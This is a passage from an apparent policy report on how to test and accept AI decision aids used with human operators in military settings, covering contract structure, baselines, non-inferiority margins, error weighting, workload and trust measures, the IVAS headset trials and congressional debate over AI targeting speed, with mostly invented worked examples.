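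Training hours are also an imperfect measure of experience. In the 2025 simulation, the person who approved the AI's judgments required less confidence from the AI after each correct judgment, and 20% more after the vehicle hit an explosive. Singh's dissertation reports that some architectures were sensitive to such changes in trust. If real operators behave at all similarly, those who have just seen the aid fail will use it differently from equally trained colleagues who have not, so testers should also record what the operators have seen the aid do.

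### Three hard cases

Suppose two units use the same invented vehicle aid to search 1,000 vehicles, 100 of which are hostile. The AI correctly labels 90% of the hostile vehicles and 90% of the others. In one unit, analysts look at every vehicle with the AI's label beside it. In the other, analysts see only the 180 vehicles that the AI flags, 90 of which are hostile.

The second unit saves a lot of work, but it can never find more than 90 of the 100 hostile vehicles, however good its analysts are. The first unit's analysts can find some of the other 10, although they may get tired and careless after hundreds of images. Both use the same model, but they are separate units of acceptance, and each needs its own joint result. The manual supports this reading, since it says to expect testing to vary with the model's role and how it fits into operational workflows.

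One person may supervise many machines. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has fewer remote support staff than cars, which usually works because few cars need help at the same time. But INCOSE recounts that when power cuts in San Francisco stalled many of the cars at once, demand for help rose suddenly.

A military supervisor could face the same problem. Suppose one person oversees ten vehicles, and each needs three minutes of help per hour, leaving half of each hour free. If jamming stops six vehicles at once, the last waits 15 minutes for help. A test of one supervisor with one vehicle would never produce that delay. The unit to accept is the supervisor with all ten vehicles, and the test has to include failures that affect several of them at once.

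An AI upstream of the invented vehicle aid might delete images that appear empty, without the operators knowing, and wrongly delete 10% of those with vehicles in them. Operators who correctly identify 93% of the vehicles they see would then identify only about 84% of the vehicles the camera recorded, but a test that begins at the operator's screen would still give a score of 93%.

The concept of reliance can't describe this problem, because the filter never gives operators an answer to accept or reject. Operators might also mistake two reports for independent confirmation that a road is empty when the same filter processed both.

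According to the manual, AI-enabled systems will probably contain several models, and testers should consider each one as well as their combined outcome. But this helps only if the testers know the filter exists, and they may not, because it may belong to a different program. They should trace the data back to the sensor before deciding where the unit begins, then run the chain with the filter on and off. During the test, operators should know exactly as much about the filter as they would in the field.

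### Paying the supplier and fielding the system

Contract acceptance is the buyer's agreement that a supplier has delivered what it promised, and it normally leads to payment. It draws on developmental testing, while the fielding decision draws on operational testing, which according to the National Academies also covers tactics and how units will operate.

A supplier could reasonably object to a contract that made payment depend on joint performance, because it doesn't control how the military trains or staffs its units. If operators of the invented aid missed the pass mark because their unit gave them two hours of training instead of eight, the supplier would lose money over the unit's decision.

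The division of work makes this worse. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods for testing AI models don't suit Pentagon programs, because one organization develops the system and another tests it. Development can also involve several parties. In a student competition sponsored by the US Army, six university teams designed systems for the same kind of minefield crossing that Singh and Szajnfarber simulated. They had to use mine detectors that they could not modify or retrain, and that had been trained in conditions that only partly matched the mission. Such a team can't fairly be held responsible for the detector's accuracy, nor can the supplier for how the team uses it.

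But suppliers often do control the display, the alert threshold and the training course, all of which affect what operators do with the AI's answers. A contract that ignored joint performance would give the supplier little reason to get those parts right. There are at least three ways to deal with this.

The government could provide the operators. The contract would state their background and hours of training, and the supplier would teach the course. A unit might still send whoever it can spare, so the two sides could agree on an entry check. If unaided operators in the invented example normally score 80%, the contract might require the group's unaided average to fall between 77% and 83%. Otherwise the government would find another group at its own expense. The supplier would still run some risk of being given a weaker group by chance, especially if the group were small.

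Another option is a two-part contract test. The supplier would earn most of its fee, perhaps 80%, when the equipment met its specification without operators, and the rest when government operators reached the joint pass mark. This limits the supplier's losses and still rewards a well-designed display. However, program managers under pressure may treat the first part as the real test and the second as a bonus.

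The government could also pay the supplier for the equipment alone and use joint performance only to decide whether to field it. This makes responsibilities clearest, but the government may buy an aid that makes its operators perform worse, and officials who have already paid for it may be reluctant to leave it in storage. Buying a few copies first, with an option to buy more after the joint test, would reduce that risk.

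The best choice depends on what the supplier controls. A company that sells only a model should answer only for the model, so joint performance should be considered in the fielding decision. A company that also delivers the display and the training can fairly accept a two-part test with government operators.

Whichever unit they choose, the contract should settle who pays for changes if the people and the model perform poorly together. The Pentagon's guidebook warns that if people can't work with a model in the necessary ways, the program will have to redesign it even when the AI component performs as desired. Under a contract that covers only the model, the supplier would already have met its obligations, and the government would probably have to pay for the redesign.

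## Choosing the comparison and the pass mark

Once officials have settled which unit to test, they need something to compare its result with. In the invented vehicle example, operators who adopt 60% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones score 86.8%. Whether that is good enough depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Score | Question it answers | Team at 86.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators with current equipment | 80% | Will units do better with the aid than without it? | 6.8 points better |
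| AI alone | 90% | Would the AI's answers be more accurate if nobody could change them? | 3.2 points worse |
| Better of the two | 90% | Does combining them beat choosing one? | 3.2 points worse |
| Previous software version | 88% | Does the update keep what units already have? | 1.2 points worse |
| Fixed mission threshold | 85% | Is the result good enough for the mission? | 1.8 points better |
| Ideal combination | 93.7% | How much more could operators get out of the aid? | 6.9 points short |

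These scores are all invented except the last, which follows from the first two if the operator and the AI have independent evidence and someone combines it perfectly.

### What each baseline is good for

The most important baselines represent what the official could do instead of accepting the aid. If the official rejects it, operators keep the equipment they have, so almost every test should include the unaided baseline. That baseline has to include everything operators now use. If analysts already have software that sharpens images, taking it away for the test would make the new aid look better than it is.

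The AI is better overall in this example, but the better partner can change with the conditions. Suppose 80% of the invented vehicles appear by day, when the AI is right 95% of the time and operators 80.5%. The rest appear at night, when the AI is right 70% of the time and operators 78%. The overall scores are still 90% and 80%. A unit that used the AI's answer by day and the operator's at night would be right 91.6% of the time, without anyone weighing one answer against the other. If units could follow that rule in practice, it would be a higher baseline than the AI alone.

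The previous software version is a relevant comparison when units already have an aid. An official who compared the hypothetical update only with unaided operators would approve it, even though units would lose 1.2 points relative to the version they already use.

A fixed threshold ties the result to what the mission needs, but whether a team passes also depends on how hard the test is. Suppose testers choose clear images, on which unaided operators would have scored 88%. The team, at 86.8%, would pass the 85% threshold even though the aid had made the operators worse. Testers would notice this only if they also had operators judge the same kind of images without the aid.

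The ideal combination requires flawless judgment, so it would be an unreasonable pass mark. It is more useful to engineers, because it shows how much a team could still improve. The team in the invented example has gained 6.8 of the 13.7 points that the ideal combination would add to the unaided score. With half the possible gain still missing, better training or a better display might achieve more than a better model.

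### When operators do worse than the AI alone

The team's 3.2-point shortfall against the AI alone should block fielding of this arrangement if the AI could lawfully do the task by itself, its errors are no more harmful than the team's, and testers have confirmed its 90% score in the conditions where units will use it. Sorting archived images for later study might be such a task. Meyer and Kuchar argue that an aid which doesn't improve detection has to provide some other benefit "that must be clearly specified". It is fair to require the same of an operator whose involvement lowers accuracy. If nobody can name the benefit, the official should automate the task or send the design back.

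Where law or policy reserves the decision for a person, the AI cannot be used alone. The choice is then between 86.8% accuracy with the hypothetical aid and 80% without it. If the aid were rejected for falling short of 90%, units would misidentify 68 more vehicles in every thousand.

However, a rule that keeps the operator has a purpose, and the test should check whether the operator serves that purpose. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers notes that the weapons directive's requirement for human judgment "will need to be specified as a testable hypothesis". For the invented aid, the hypothesis might be that operators working at mission pace correct at least 80% of the AI's errors. The team at 86.8% corrects only 40% of them, so it would fail this test even though it easily beats the unaided baseline.

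Rare, catastrophic errors can justify keeping the operator even if no rule requires it. Suppose the AI alone makes 100 errors among 1,000 vehicles, and in 5 of them it labels a civilian bus as hostile. The human-machine team makes 132 errors, but only one of that kind. If one such error is as bad as *k* ordinary ones, the harm is 95 + 5*k* for the AI alone and 131 + *k* for the team. The team does less harm whenever *k* is more than 9, and most commanders would probably set *k* far higher.

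The claim that a person would catch the worst mistakes is easy to make, so it needs evidence. A test with 200 ordinary vehicles would include only about one of the AI's bus errors, so testers need a separate set with many such cases. The guidebook similarly warns that representative training data are not enough when a system has to cope with very rare events.

There are also alternatives to relying on the operator as the safeguard. The guidebook describes pairing a high-performing model with a less capable component known to be safe, and using a monitor to switch between them. If the monitor is a person, according to the guidebook, the monitoring has to remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. Boredom is a real risk for an operator who encounters one dangerous error in every 200 vehicles.

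### Superiority, non-inferiority and the margin

A measured score is only an estimate, and drug regulators have detailed rules for making decisions despite this uncertainty. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) bases the decision on the 95% confidence interval for the difference between a new treatment and its comparator.

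A superiority test is used to show that the new treatment is better, and it succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above zero. A non-inferiority test is used to show that the new treatment is at most slightly worse. It succeeds if the whole interval lies above minus the non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable shortfall. In either test, a treatment that doesn't meet the standard being tested has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck.

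This table applies both tests to invented differences between operators using an aid and some baseline:

| 95% interval, in percentage points | Superior? | Non-inferior, with a margin of 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| +2.8 to +10.8 | Yes | Yes |
| −1.5 to +4.5 | No | Yes |
| −1.8 to −0.2 | No, and shown to be worse | Yes |
| −4 to +4 | No | No |
| −7.2 to +0.8 | No | No |

An interval from −4 to +4 fails because the operators could be 4 points worse, even though the interval is centered on zero. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), includes a similar example.

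A finding of "no significant difference" is not a pass, because it means only that the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The easiest way to get that result is to run a small test, which gives a wide interval. Suppose the team scored 3.2 points below the AI alone, with an interval from −7.2 to +0.8. A developer could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the best estimate would be a loss of 3.2 points and the loss could plausibly be 7.

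A fixed threshold raises the same problem. If the team's score of 86.8% is uncertain by 4 points either way, the true figure could be as low as 82.8%, so the test has not shown that the team meets the 85% threshold. The requirement should specify whether the measured score or the lower end of its interval must reach 85%.

An interval from −1.8 to −0.2 passes the non-inferiority test even though the operators are demonstrably worse. The FDA also gives an example of this. A margin allows such a result, so the choice of margin needs a good reason.

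The FDA allows a margin no larger than the whole benefit that the comparator is known to provide, and usually expects a smaller one. Suppose an earlier trial found that the previous version of the invented aid raised accuracy by 8 points, with an interval from 5 to 11. The margin for the new version could not exceed 5 points, because a version 5 points worse than the old one might be no better than no aid. Under the European Medicines Agency's method, a margin of 2 points would preserve at least (5 − 2) ÷ 5, or 60%, of the benefit, provided the old version still works as well as it did in that trial.

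That calculation doesn't show that a loss of 2 points is tolerable. The agency also wants a clinical reason for the margin, based on what the loss would mean for patients. The military equivalent is to ask commanders whether they would accept 20 more misidentified vehicles in every thousand. If they would accept only five, the margin is half a point, and the test may become too large to run. In that case, the agency advises admitting that the trial cannot settle the matter, instead of choosing a margin the trial can meet.

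Officials have to fix the margin before the test. The agency considers it rarely acceptable to change a superiority test into a non-inferiority test once the trial has begun, because this is often an attempt to rescue a failure. Otherwise, a developer whose aid had failed to beat unaided operators could choose a margin to fit the result and announce that the aid was "no worse".

Poor testing can also help an aid pass a non-inferiority test. If operators ignore the aid, or the images are so easy that everyone gets them right, aided and unaided scores will look alike, which makes non-inferiority easier to show and superiority harder. The agency calls a trial's ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity" and regards adding a third group on a placebo as the best way to check it.

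Testers can compare no aid, the old version and the new version in a single test. Doctors often can't ethically withhold a treatment that works, but asking operators to label stored images without help does no harm. If the old version doesn't produce roughly its usual gain over no aid, testers should not trust a finding that the new version is just as good.

### Faster and no less accurate

An aid can be worth having without making operators more accurate, for example if it saves them time. A mixed criterion for the invented vehicle aid might require aided operators to decide faster than unaided operators and to be non-inferior in accuracy, with a margin of 2 points. Testers should take both measurements from the same trials, because operators can speed up by checking less.

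Requiring both results does not increase the 2.5% risk of a false pass. Accepting either one would raise it to as much as 5%, because an aid with no real benefit would have two chances to pass by luck.

Suppose the invented aid cuts the average decision from 60 seconds to 40, and the interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −3 to +1 points. The aid fails, however convincing the gain in speed. When a trial is being planned, the European Medicines Agency rejects the argument that another advantage justifies a wider margin, because that advantage is still only an assumption. Once the trial has demonstrated the advantage, regulators can weigh it against a modest loss. A decision authority could likewise accept some loss of accuracy in return for speed, but should record this as an exception and not as a pass.

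### What "as good as a human" means

The Department of Defense guidebook warns that comparative requirements, such as "detects targets as well as humans", are hard to establish. It lists several ambiguities and calls human baselines "ill-defined", especially for tasks likely to involve AI.

Each ambiguity has a workable answer. These are for the invented vehicle aid:

| Ambiguity | Specification |
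|---|---|
| Peak or average performance? | The average over all operators and all vehicles, with 80% of the vehicles seen by day and 20% at night |
| Less likely to perform badly? | A separate limit: no more than one operator in ten may score below 75% with the aid, and the average at night may not be more than 3 points below the unaided average |
| Best human or average human? | The average of qualified operators chosen at random from the units that will receive the aid |
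| Human performance under what conditions? | The same operators with their current equipment and the same time limit, judging comparable vehicles during the same test |

The choice between the best and the average human can decide the result. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan experimental research, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its expert baseline. This is a sensible way to set a demanding standard for AI but would be a poor basis for a fielding decision. For example, if two hypothetical operators each identify 80% of vehicles correctly and err independently, at least one is right on 96% of vehicles. With three operators, the figure is 99%. No single operator performs that well, and the baseline rises with every operator the testers add.

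Comparing the aid with the best operator has a milder version of the same fault. If the true abilities of 20 operators average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of them will typically be around 89%, but a unit can't staff every shift with that person.

An average can mislead too, if the developer recruits beginners. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to report how many people were in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Evaluators who describe these people as experts must also state their field and their education or experience. *TasteVal* went further and paid its experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. In a military test, operators who receive a day's training on the new aid should also get a refresher on their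 current equipment, or the comparison will partly measure the difference in training.

### Soldiers with and without the IVAS headset

The US Army has compared soldiers using the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a Microsoft headset that combines night vision with a digital display, with soldiers using their existing equipment. The trial is a useful precedent for this kind of comparison, but it tested a display, not an AI, so it provides no evidence about how soldiers respond to an AI's advice.

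*Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an entry in the annual report of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes the trial in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also used each set of equipment on three live-fire ranges, individually, in pairs and in squads, by day and by night.

The company was more successful in its missions with its current equipment than with the headset. On the range for pairs, soldiers with the headset hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, nausea or eyestrain.

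The public entry gives no figures for these comparisons and no results for the other two ranges. With only three missions, luck or differences between the scenarios could have affected the result. A year later, DOT&E said it could not determine the headset's operational effectiveness, because the version tested did not represent the one intended for production. The trial is therefore good evidence that this version didn't help soldiers, but weaker evidence about whether such a headset could.

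Earlier, in late 2019, special forces soldiers and Army Rangers had liked a few functions, such as text translation, but had not considered most of the headset's capabilities an improvement on their current equipment, according to DOT&E. The Army ran several more comparisons in April 2021, but DOT&E left the detailed results out of its public report.

The program also lacked a pass mark for user acceptance, one of its main measures. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that officials had surveyed soldiers without defining a minimum level of acceptance. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion as a result. The Army replied that this figure was a ten-year contract ceiling. It also said that fatigue, weather and habit influence soldiers' opinions, and that soldiers had been slow to accept night-vision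 goggles too.

That is a reasonable objection to using opinions as the pass mark, but a much weaker one to counting hits on a range. The command responsible for Army modernization came close to a better criterion when it described acceptance as "a Soldier doing their job better and quicker using IVAS". To make that a test, officials would have needed to specify the tasks, the baseline equipment and the improvement required.

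In December 2020, about 18 months before the main comparison, the Pentagon authorized the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets. Even after the poor results, the Army planned to field 5,000 of the version it had tested, with better reliability, and 5,000 of an improved version. DOT&E reported that in 2024 the program office held only internal events for the next version, which were not meant to be operationally representative. It also reported that in April 2025 the Army canceled that version's operational assessment and stopped work on every version in favor of a successor program.

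The Army bought nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets before deciding not to field them, and they are now obsolete. Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) quotes the Government Accountability Office as saying that soldiers in an Army evaluation noted that the headsets "did not perform better than existing equipment". Army officials told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that they decided against fielding the headsets because of soldiers' feedback and unacceptable reliability.

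## Measures besides accuracy

The Army surveyed soldiers about the IVAS headset without deciding how much soldier acceptance would be enough. Setting a minimum score would not have solved the problem, because how much soldiers like equipment does not always match how well they perform with it. An acceptance test needs measures besides accuracy, but officials have to decide which of them should be grounds for rejecting a system.

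One way to sort these measures is to separate outcomes, which commanders care about in themselves, from process measures, which matter to them only because they may change outcomes. The escape of a hostile vehicle and a mistaken attack on a bus are outcomes, so they can carry a pass mark. Operators' trust in an aid is a process measure, which can help explain an outcome but shouldn't decide whether a system passes.

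*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021), a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, proposes categories of measures for human-machine teams. According to the briefing, no such team had yet gone through test and evaluation. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a January 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland research center, recommends measuring whatever drives mission success, even if the algorithm's speed and precision are easier to measure.

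For an advisory aid, these are the main candidates:

| Measure | How testers take it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a correct decision | Log when the image appears and when the operator gives a final answer | Pass mark |
| Errors weighted by consequence | Count each kind of error and multiply by a weight fixed before the test | Pass mark |
| Detection of and recovery from AI failure | Make the aid fail without warning and time the response | Pass mark |
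| Performance after the AI is withdrawn | Test operators without the aid once they are used to it | Pass mark |
| Reliance when the AI is right and when it is wrong | Compare the operator's answers with the AI's, case by case | Explanation |
| Workload | Have operators rate the effort after a task | Explanation, sometimes with an upper limit |
| Situation awareness | Pause a simulation and ask what is happening | Explanation |
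| Trust and satisfaction | Give operators a questionnaire | Explanation |

### Speed and the cost of errors

Average time to a correct decision can favor a crew that rushes. Suppose one crew identifies 90 of 100 vehicles correctly, taking 40 seconds on average, while another rushes and gets only the 70 easiest right, taking 25 seconds. The hasty crew has the better average because its wrong answers aren't counted. A safer measure is the share of all vehicles that a crew identifies correctly before a deadline based on the mission. If vehicles stay in view for a minute and the slower crew gets 86 right in that time, it scores 86 percent to the hasty crew's 70.

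Unlike some of the DASH speed figures, the measured time has to include the operator's checking.

A deadline still treats all errors alike. A weighted loss gives each kind of error a cost and adds up the costs, so a lower total is better. Suppose operators could use the invented vehicle aid under either a careful procedure or a fast one. Testers try both on 1,000 vehicles, half of them hostile, and assume that units fire on everything the operators call hostile:

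| Result (invented) | Careful procedure | Fast procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Typical decision time | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| False engagements (attacks on vehicles that aren't hostile) | 20 | 40 |
| Hostile vehicles missed | 50 | 30 |
| Hostile vehicles identified too late | 60 | 20 |
| Accuracy, ignoring lateness | 93% | 93% |

Accuracy can't separate the two procedures. If a late identification is as bad as a miss, because the vehicle gets away in both cases, the loss is:

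loss = weight of a false engagement × false engagements + weight of an escape × (missed + late)

The better procedure depends on the weights:

| Weight of a false engagement | Weight of an escape | Loss, careful | Loss, fast | Better procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 130 | 90 | Fast |
| 3 | 1 | 170 | 170 | Neither |
| 10 | 1 | 310 | 450 | Careful |
| 10 | 5 | 750 | 650 | Fast |

The fast procedure prevents 60 escapes but causes 20 more false engagements, so it is worse whenever a false engagement is more than three times as bad as an escape. A unit patrolling a town might consider a false engagement at least ten times as bad. The last row could describe a unit whose attackers will open fire if they get through, which makes each escape much worse.

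Plain accuracy also has weights, since it counts a false engagement and a miss as equally bad and ignores lateness, so using it would not answer a developer's objection that the weights are arbitrary. Commanders should set the weights before the test, and testers should report the ratio of weights at which the ranking changes, so that an official who disagrees with the weights can still use the result.

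More seriously, a weighted total lets enough speed offset any number of false engagements. Officials can prevent this by setting a separate limit on false engagements. If the invented requirement allowed at most 25 per 1,000 vehicles, the fast procedure would fail under any weights.

### The dispute in Congress over targeting speed

Two congressional hearings in 2026 revealed a disagreement over which of these measures matters. At a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing on 14 May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer made the case for speed. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, credits the Pentagon's Maven Smart System and its data platform with enabling American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He writes that they compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that the time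 needed to synchronize targeting across the Middle East command fell from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably cover different steps, but he defines neither.

Stanley writes that the best computer vision models mean nothing inside a broken workflow. However, his evidence that the new workflow succeeds is its speed, the number of targets struck and growth in use. His statement includes no error rate. He compares accuracy only once, writing that advanced AI often sifts data more accurately than an analyst alone, and does not report how accurate analysts are when they use the AI. He nevertheless considers the question of whether it works settled, and wants to extend it to more than three million users.

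At a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026).

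The Pentagon's official counted strikes and seconds, while the critics wanted to know whether the person who approves a strike has really checked it. That can't be determined from the number of strikes or approvals. Even a low error rate would matter at this scale, since a hypothetical rate of 1% would mean 130 wrong targets out of 13,000.

Testers could examine the critics' claim by inserting wrong targets into an exercise and counting how many the reviewers stop. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers stop 18 of 20 when a target arrives every ten minutes, but only 6 of 20 when one arrives every minute. Much of the extra speed would then have come from weaker checking. If they stopped 18 at both speeds, the critics' claim would be much weaker for that system.

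### When the AI fails or is unavailable

Testers can also measure how operators cope when an aid fails completely. In an exercise, a simulated lens fault might make the hypothetical vehicle aid label every vehicle "not hostile" for ten minutes. Testers would record how many operators notice, how long they take, how many hostile vehicles they miss before noticing, and how soon they return to their unaided score of 80%. A pass mark might require nine operators in ten to notice within two minutes.

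Testers should keep these failures rare and unannounced, because operators who expect a fault will look for one. They should also count how often operators abandon an aid that is working. An operator who switched the aid off at every doubt would catch every failure but lose most of the benefit.

Jamming or a power cut may disable the aid mid-mission, and testers can simulate this by switching it off without warning. Long use may also erode operators' skill, which takes a longer study to detect. Testers would measure unaided performance before units receive the aid and again after, say, three months of use. They also need a comparison group that keeps its current equipment, because people improve with practice. If unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 75% among the invented aid's users but rose from 80% to 82% in the comparison group, the aid would have lowered its users' unaided accuracy by about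 7 points, not 5.

Whether that loss is acceptable depends on where the unit will work. A headquarters with reliable power might tolerate it, but a unit that expects jamming probably should not. If an urgent purchase does not leave three months for the study, testers could begin it with the first units to receive the aid.

### Reliance, workload and awareness

If a team fails, process measures such as reliance on the AI help engineers find out why. To measure reliance, testers can have operators answer before they see the AI's answer and then let them revise their answers. But this alters the task and may encourage under-reliance. If the real display shows the AI's answer immediately, testers can instead have comparable operators judge the same images without the AI.

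Suppose unaided operators are right on 80% of the images the invented aid gets wrong, and aided operators are right on only 50%. The aid's mistakes then lower operators' accuracy on those images by 30 percentage points. Testers can make the same comparison on the images the aid gets right to see how much its correct answers help. A pass mark for reliance itself would be a mistake, because even the ideal operator with a yes-or-no aid adopts many of its wrong answers.

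The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a task, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also see all 15 possible pairs of these items and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item becomes its weight in the average. Many researchers skip the pairs and take an unweighted average.

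Analysts might report a lower workload because the aid has taken over the dull part of the work, or because they have stopped checking its answers. Testers need the reliance figures to tell whether the lower score is an improvement.

Aviation has long used ratings of this kind. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) explains that pilot rating scales were designed to evaluate the pilot and aircraft together, so the ratings also reflect the pilot's skill, alertness and judgment. One scale rates how prone an aircraft is to pilot-induced oscillation, which can't be found by testing the aircraft without a pilot because it occurs when the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep amplifying each other.

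On the Bedford workload scale, pilots answer up to three yes-or-no questions about a specific flight task and then choose a rating:

| Pilot's judgment | Rating |
|---|---|
| Workload was satisfactory | 1 to 3 |
| Workload was tolerable but not satisfactory | 4 to 6 |
| The pilot could complete the task, but the workload was not tolerable | 7 to 9 |
| The pilot had to abandon the task | 10 |

These ratings are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not equal steps, so a 6 is not twice as bad as a 3. Averages can therefore mislead. If five operators rate their workload 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, and five others rate it 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, both groups average 3.4, but one operator in the first group was barely coping. A workload limit should instead restrict the share of operators who give high ratings, for example by allowing no more than one in ten to rate their workload 7 or higher.

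According to Defense Acquisition Magazine, nobody has yet developed a rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI. The method is also limited because an operator can't feel that a label is wrong in the way a pilot can feel that an aircraft is hard to control. Operators who had misidentified half the vehicles might sincerely report that they completed the task with effort to spare.

Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Testers measure it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) by freezing a simulation at unpredictable moments, blanking the screens and asking questions with known answers. Users of the invented vehicle aid might have to say from memory how many vehicles are on the road, which one threatens a friendly unit and where it will be in two minutes.

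Operators' answers to questions asked while a simulation is frozen can show whether they missed a hostile vehicle because they never noticed it or because they misjudged it. But a crew could know where every vehicle is and still call a friendly truck hostile, so measuring awareness doesn't replace counting errors. The technique also needs a simulator, since testers can't freeze a live exercise in the same way.

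### Why trust makes a poor pass mark

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the technology, from the trust that people develop in it. People can easily trust a system more or less than it deserves. Suppose the invented vehicle aid is right 90% of the time in summer but only 70% in snow. Operators who learned to trust it in summer and now adopt all its answers will be right 70% of the time in snow, ten points worse than without it. In the field they may not find out that they were wrong for months, if ever, so a trust survey in January could still produce excellent scores.

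In the sonar experiment by Smith and colleagues, tired operators lost trust in the software although their accuracy with it stayed steady. The software might therefore have failed an acceptance test based on trust because its users were tired.

*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) notes that designers and testers routinely use trust as a goal, although it may not perfectly predict reliance. The survey in the title, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, is the most popular of its kind. The expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) points out that the survey's creators tested single words but published full statements, without reporting how they got from one to the other. The reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had tested the statements. In 2025, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*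 still described the survey as commonly used but not yet comprehensively validated.

*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) reports that, until recently, researchers could learn about trust only by observing how much people relied on a system. IDA built an alternative, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which asks people how well they understand the system and how well they think it performs. In studies with military-affiliated and civilian participants, TOAST scores predicted scores on related measures. That is good evidence that TOAST measures trust, but it doesn't show that people with high scores make better decisions. For an acceptance test, observing what people do comes closer to measuring what officials need to know.

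Questionnaires can still help explain a failure. If operators reject most of the aid's right answers and also report that they don't understand it, better training is an obvious remedy to try. Testers can also check whether trust is calibrated by asking operators how likely the aid is to be right on each image. If users of the invented aid say it is 95% likely to be right on snow images, where it is right 70% of the time, they overestimate its accuracy by 25 percentage points. A trust score can't reveal that error unless testers compare it with the aid's actual record.

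ARLIS would also count whether operators find a tool useful, usable and trustworthy as part of the human-machine system's performance. It warns in its report that expensive development will go to waste if operators don't adopt the result. An ordinary test could miss this problem, because the operators usually have to use the equipment. To measure adoption, testers can let operators choose between the aid and their current equipment in the last few sessions, and log what they pick. If, for example, 15 of 20 operators leave the aid switched off, the program has a problem even if all 20 rated it highly on the questionnaire.

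## Writing a joint-performance requirement that can be tested

Choices about the unit, the baseline and the measure have no force until someone writes them into a document that suppliers and testers must follow. A first draft for the invented vehicle aid might read:

> The algorithm shall identify vehicles with 90% accuracy.

The hypothetical AI already meets the draft requirement, since it is right 90% of the time on its own. The draft leaves out the operators, and two honest testers could get very different results by choosing different images.

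### Rewriting the sentence

The first change is to the subject, and the number has to change with it. In this example 90% is simply what the AI happens to achieve, while the mission needs 85%:

> Operators using the aid shall identify at least 85% of vehicles correctly.

A program could still meet that with its three best analysts after a month of practice. The next draft therefore fixes who the operators are and how much training they get, which should be no more than units will really provide:

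> Imagery analysts, chosen at random from the units due to receive the aid and trained on it for eight hours, shall correctly identify at least 85% of vehicles.

The vehicles need the same treatment. Suppose operators using the aid are right on 89% of vehicles by day and 78% at night. If 80% of the mission's vehicles appear by day, the score is 0.8 × 89 + 0.2 × 78 = 86.8%, which passes. If testers make half the images night ones to learn more about the harder condition, the unweighted average is 83.5%, and the same operators fail. The requirement should allow extra night images but make testers weight the results to match the mission's mix of day and night. Testers should also keep the share of hostile vehicles realistic, because people may search differently when targets are rare, and weighting can't correct for that.

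Pace and time come next. Analysts who see twenty images in a quiet room may do much better than they would three hours into a watch:

> Imagery analysts, chosen at random from the units that will receive the aid and trained on it for eight hours, shall correctly label at least 85% of vehicles as hostile or not hostile within 60 seconds, during a four-hour watch, on mission recordings weighted 80% day and 20% night.

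How a test scores missing answers can decide its result. Suppose the operators label 868 of 1,000 vehicles correctly and 92 wrongly, and don't answer in time for the other 40. Counting the 40 as failures gives an accuracy of 86.8%. Leaving them out raises it to 90.4% (868 ÷ 960) and rewards operators for skipping hard cases. The requirement should therefore count late and blank answers as wrong, even when the aid has crashed, because a crash in the field would also leave the vehicle unidentified.

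Finally, the requirement must specify whether the 85% applies to the measured score or to the lower end of its confidence interval. With an uncertainty of 4 points either way, applying it to the lower end would require a measured score of 89%. The finished text below applies the 85% to the measured score and uses the stricter statistical test only for the comparison with current equipment. A service more concerned about a false pass than a delay could use the stricter test for both.

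### The finished text

All the figures in this requirement are invented:

1. **Task.** Operators using the aid shall label each vehicle "hostile" or "not hostile" within 60 seconds of its image appearing. The score is the percentage of vehicles with a correct final label in that time.
2. **Threshold and objective.** The operators' average score shall be at least 85% (threshold) and should reach 92% (objective).
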